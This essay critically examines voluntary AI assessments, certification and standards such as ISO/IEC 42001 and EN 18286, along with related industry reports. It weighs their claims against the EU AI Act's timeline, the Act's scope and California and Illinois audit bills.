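*Trustworthiness of AI* (Nad, Scher and Königstorfer, 2024) is a white paper from the testing and certification company SGS and its partners. It starts from seven requirements that an EU expert group drew up, including robustness, transparency and fairness, and concludes that "trust in AI can be established by sufficiently addressing these requirements". This conclusion confuses whether an AI system deserves trust with whether people trust it.

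Nad and colleagues immediately add that the requirements often lack a clear definition and that what counts as fair depends heavily on context. This admission is more useful to a buyer than the claim, because nobody can certify an undefined property.

A researcher could directly and cheaply test whether certificates build trust by giving hospital buyers a description of some X-ray software, including its test results, and adding an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to a random half of the copies. Suppose the certificate raised the share willing to buy software with good test results from 50% to 65%, and the share willing to buy software with poor results from 20% to 35%. Certification would then have built trust, but it would also have led some buyers to trust software despite test results that should have warned them against it.

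### Claims about processes and performance

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is more careful. The Forum, an industry association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues that outside assessments can "complement – but do not replace" a developer's own safety work and governance. The report expressly leaves out regulatory compliance, so anyone who cites it to show that audits complement regulation is misusing it.

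The Forum describes three possible functions for outside assessors, and each supports a different claim about a model. In *confirmation*, assessors check the developer's own tests by rerunning them or reviewing the method. They might ask whether a test of a model's ability to help with biological weapons measures anything beyond general knowledge of microbiology. In a *robustness* assessment, they choose their own methods and may try to break the model's safeguards. In *supplementation*, they provide the developer with expertise or extra staff.

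An assessor who only reruns tests can confirm a score but will miss any danger the tests don't cover, which an assessor who chooses the methods might find. Supplementation may involve no check on the developer's claims, and if the outsiders work under the developer's control, ISO would call the result a first-party assessment. A company could describe any of this work as "third-party assessment" in a press release. The Forum acknowledges that it has not yet matched its terms to those in existing standards, but plans to.

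The evidence in the Forum's report is thin in places. It says that rerunning tests "often reveals subtle but important issues", such as errors in the original test or a model's sensitivity to small changes in wording, but gives no count or specific case. It also describes approaches that the Forum's members have "used or considered", so a reader can't tell whether a particular company uses any of them.

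The Forum says developers bring in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". It argues for relying heavily on internal teams because they know their systems best. That is a good argument, but those teams are still tempted to report good news. Brundage and colleagues say outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries.

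The Forum says openly that few organisations can do this work and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. Both statements are accurate, and the Forum deserves credit for making them, but they can also be convenient for developers. In California, business groups argued that AI auditing was too immature to be made compulsory.

Some claims are about the assessors. In a foreword to EY's paper, Lee White, who heads the International Federation of Accountants, writes that accountants are "already equipped to evaluate systems". One way to test this claim would be to give teams of accountants AI systems with planted faults and count how many they find. The paper itself is more cautious and says that credible assessments require technical knowledge of AI. It also compares assessment frameworks, including New York's bias-audit law, but covers only the law's purpose and method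 and not its results, which were poor.

A table in Nad and colleagues' white paper lists dozens of standards and shows which of the seven requirements each one addresses. ISO/IEC 42001 is marked as addressing all seven. The table is a helpful reading guide, but a vendor could easily misuse the ISO/IEC 42001 row as evidence that a product is robust and fair, although the standard sets no minimum for either.

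The most useful part of EY's paper is its list of problems. EY warns that a model's results can drift over time and leave an assessment "outdated and misleading", that words like "fairness" may be too vague to assess, and that assessors may have conflicts of interest. It also asks policymakers to correct false expectations of what an assessment involves. A buyer could use these problems to question any assessor, including EY.

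### One claim about the law, worked through

BSI publishes British standards and also sells certification, training and AI testing. It announced the British edition of EN 18286, the quality management standard for the AI Act, in a press release of 23 July 2026 titled *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches*. BSI said the standard could help any organisation manage risk, "whilst providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act".

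Whether this legal claim is true depends on when the presumption began and which articles it covers. The Commission's Joint Research Centre explains in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that standards create a presumption "provided they are published in the Official Journal". Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives the dates when the standard was adopted and cited.

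Two days before the press release, BSI had described the standard's legal status accurately in the slides for a webinar. The slides, *EN 18286* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), list the standard as "not yet cited" and call it "presumption-ready at OJEU citation", meaning that the presumption would begin once the Official Journal cited it. The day after the press release, BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) linked the standard to Article 17 and did not mention a presumption.

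| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 21 July 2026 | Naderi and colleagues tell BSI's webinar audience that the Official Journal has not cited it |
| 23 July 2026 | BSI's press release says it provides a presumption of conformity |
| 24 July 2026 | BSI's second article mentions only Article 17 |
| 14 October 2026 | The Commission's citation takes effect |
| 2 December 2027 | The first high-risk duties apply |

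The press release was therefore 83 days early. This probably did little harm, because no provider will need the presumption of conformity before December 2027. But the Commission could have refused to cite the standard, and a company that had bought it for the presumption would then have had useful guidance with no special legal effect.

The citation settled the date, but the scope is still limited to Article 17(1) and part of Article 11(1). The standard does not cover risk management, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy or cybersecurity, for which Naderi and colleagues list five separate drafts. They also state that EN 18286 is not a procedure for assessing a product. Even if the company with the CV tool followed the standard perfectly, it would still have to prove, without a presumption of conformity, that the tool is accurate enough.

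BSI could accurately say that, since 14 October, a provider that follows EN 18286 can claim a presumption of conformity with the parts of Articles 11 and 17 that the standard covers, though there is some legal doubt about Article 17. That is still worth having, but it is much narrower than the presumption of conformity "with the EU AI Act" that BSI claims.

BSI's phrase "any organization" needs a similar correction. Naderi and colleagues checked whether each clause of the standard suits providers whose systems are not high-risk. They judged about 47% of the clauses fully assessable and another 37% assessable after some reinterpretation. The remaining 16% lose their content because they concern legal duties that such providers don't have. EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, so without a clear statement of the provider's aims, a certificate of quality "collapses toward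 an empty statement". This is unusually candid for a webinar that ends by advertising BSI's services.

However, BSI wrongly claims on one of the slides advertising those services that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system in the EU will need a third-party conformity assessment. The exaggeration serves BSI's own interest, but the claim is wrong because it contradicts Article 43 of the Act. The provider of the CV tool will assess it internally, and an employer that only uses the tool doesn't have to put it through a conformity assessment. EY, which also sells assessments, correctly states in its summary of the Act that third parties are necessary only "for certain AI applications".

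### How voluntary assessment can help the law

Authors who sell assessments seldom present them as an alternative to regulation. Ducouret and Iranfar call regulation "a catalyst for trusted adoption", and EY asks policymakers to consider both voluntary and compulsory assessments. Whether voluntary assessments help a law depends on what companies and regulators then do.

Harmonised standards can make vague duties more definite. CEN-CENELEC argue that they "help turn regulation into usable engineering practice", and EN 18286 does this for the procedures in Article 17. The argument is weaker for the vaguest parts of the Act. No harmonised standard yet specifies how the maker of the CV tool should measure an appropriate level of accuracy, and a future one may let the maker set the threshold.

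Companies can also use voluntary standards to prepare. Naderi and colleagues compare ISO/IEC 42001 with six things that Article 17 requires and find nothing in the standard that corresponds to three of them: a strategy for complying with the Act, the reporting of serious incidents, and communication with authorities. The overlap is high in leadership, planning, staff and documents. A certified company would therefore already have done a good part of the management work, but less of the work on individual systems. This is BSI's own judgement of two standards it sells, and a fair test won't be possible until authorities can compare the files of certified and uncertified providers.

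A regulator with few inspectors might gain the most. In the earlier calculation, 200 of the 1,000 systems are unsound. Suppose that every maker applies for a voluntary assessment, that the regulator has time for 100 inspections, and that an inspection always detects an unsound system.

| | Strict assessment | Lax assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound systems found by inspecting 100 at random | 20 | 20 |
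| Unsound systems found by inspecting 100 without a certificate | 82 | 67 |
| Unsound systems with a certificate, which the second plan never reaches | 20 | 120 |

Inspecting only uncertified systems appears to work well whether the assessment is strict or lax, because the authority finds three or four times as many unsound ones. But if the assessment is lax, most unsound systems have certificates, and the authority never inspects them. It could discover this by using half of its inspections on certified systems. Among those 50, it would expect to find about one unsound system if the assessment is strict and about seven if it is lax. Voluntary certificates can thus help a regulator find more unsound systems, provided that it keeps inspecting some of the companies that hold certificates.

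### How voluntary assessment can displace the law

A voluntary scheme complements a law if regulators can still demand evidence, inspect and punish as before, and injured people can still sue. It starts to displace the law when joining the scheme, or waiting for it, takes away any of those powers or the right to sue.

In the EU, the people who write standards have already had some influence over when a binding law takes effect, even though none of them had a vote on it. Using a harmonised standard is voluntary, and the duties of providers are in the AI Act itself. Yet the Council of the EU's text of the Digital Omnibus (2026) refers to "the delayed preparation of standards" in its reasons for amending the Act, and lawmakers postponed the rules for the uses listed in Annex III by 16 months.

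The standards could have arrived too late even if nobody had worked slowly on purpose. The Commission asked for them on 22 May 2023, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the European Ombudsman's inquiry. ITU reports that standards often take 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication. At the slow end of that range, they would have appeared in May 2026, about ten weeks before the original deadline for the CV tool, which is too little time for a company to redesign its testing.

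The case for postponement is serious, since a small company could hardly know how to demonstrate "appropriate" accuracy without a standard. But the Commission could have written common specifications instead. To avoid a repeat, lawmakers could set a date by which the Commission must write them if the standards are late.

The Act also exempts providers of biometric software from outside assessment by a notified body if they follow harmonised standards, which are voluntary. They may then assess themselves. This could be a sensible exchange if the standards contain demanding tests with clear limits. If the standards mainly prescribe procedures, the public loses an independent check and gets little in return.

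Granting immunity displaces the law most completely. The first version of California's SB 813 offered immunity to developers with certified products, but the enacted version lets injured people keep their claims.

Civil society groups take different positions because they worry about different stages of the process. ANEC, the consumer organisation, helped to write EN 18286 and, according to CEN-CENELEC, pressed for stronger consumer protection and accountability. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about how the standards bodies work. Uuk reports that other groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act. These positions are compatible, since one can want a voluntary standard, an open process for writing it and a regulator that checks the results.

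ITU also notes that few companies adopt formal AI standards. Many use faster, unofficial frameworks from industry, and ITU warns that companies can choose whichever one suits them. A company that chose the easiest framework could still truthfully report that it had passed a voluntary assessment. That assessment would fill no gap in the law, but the company might cite it as a reason for lawmakers to wait.

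An organisation's requests to lawmakers are often better evidence of its aims than its reports. Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier, sponsored SB 813, a bill that initially gave certified products near-total immunity. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, which makes them pay for yearly audits and gives them no immunity in return. When a report describes voluntary assessment as a complement to regulation, a reader can look up which bills its author has supported and what legal benefit each bill offered for passing an assessment.
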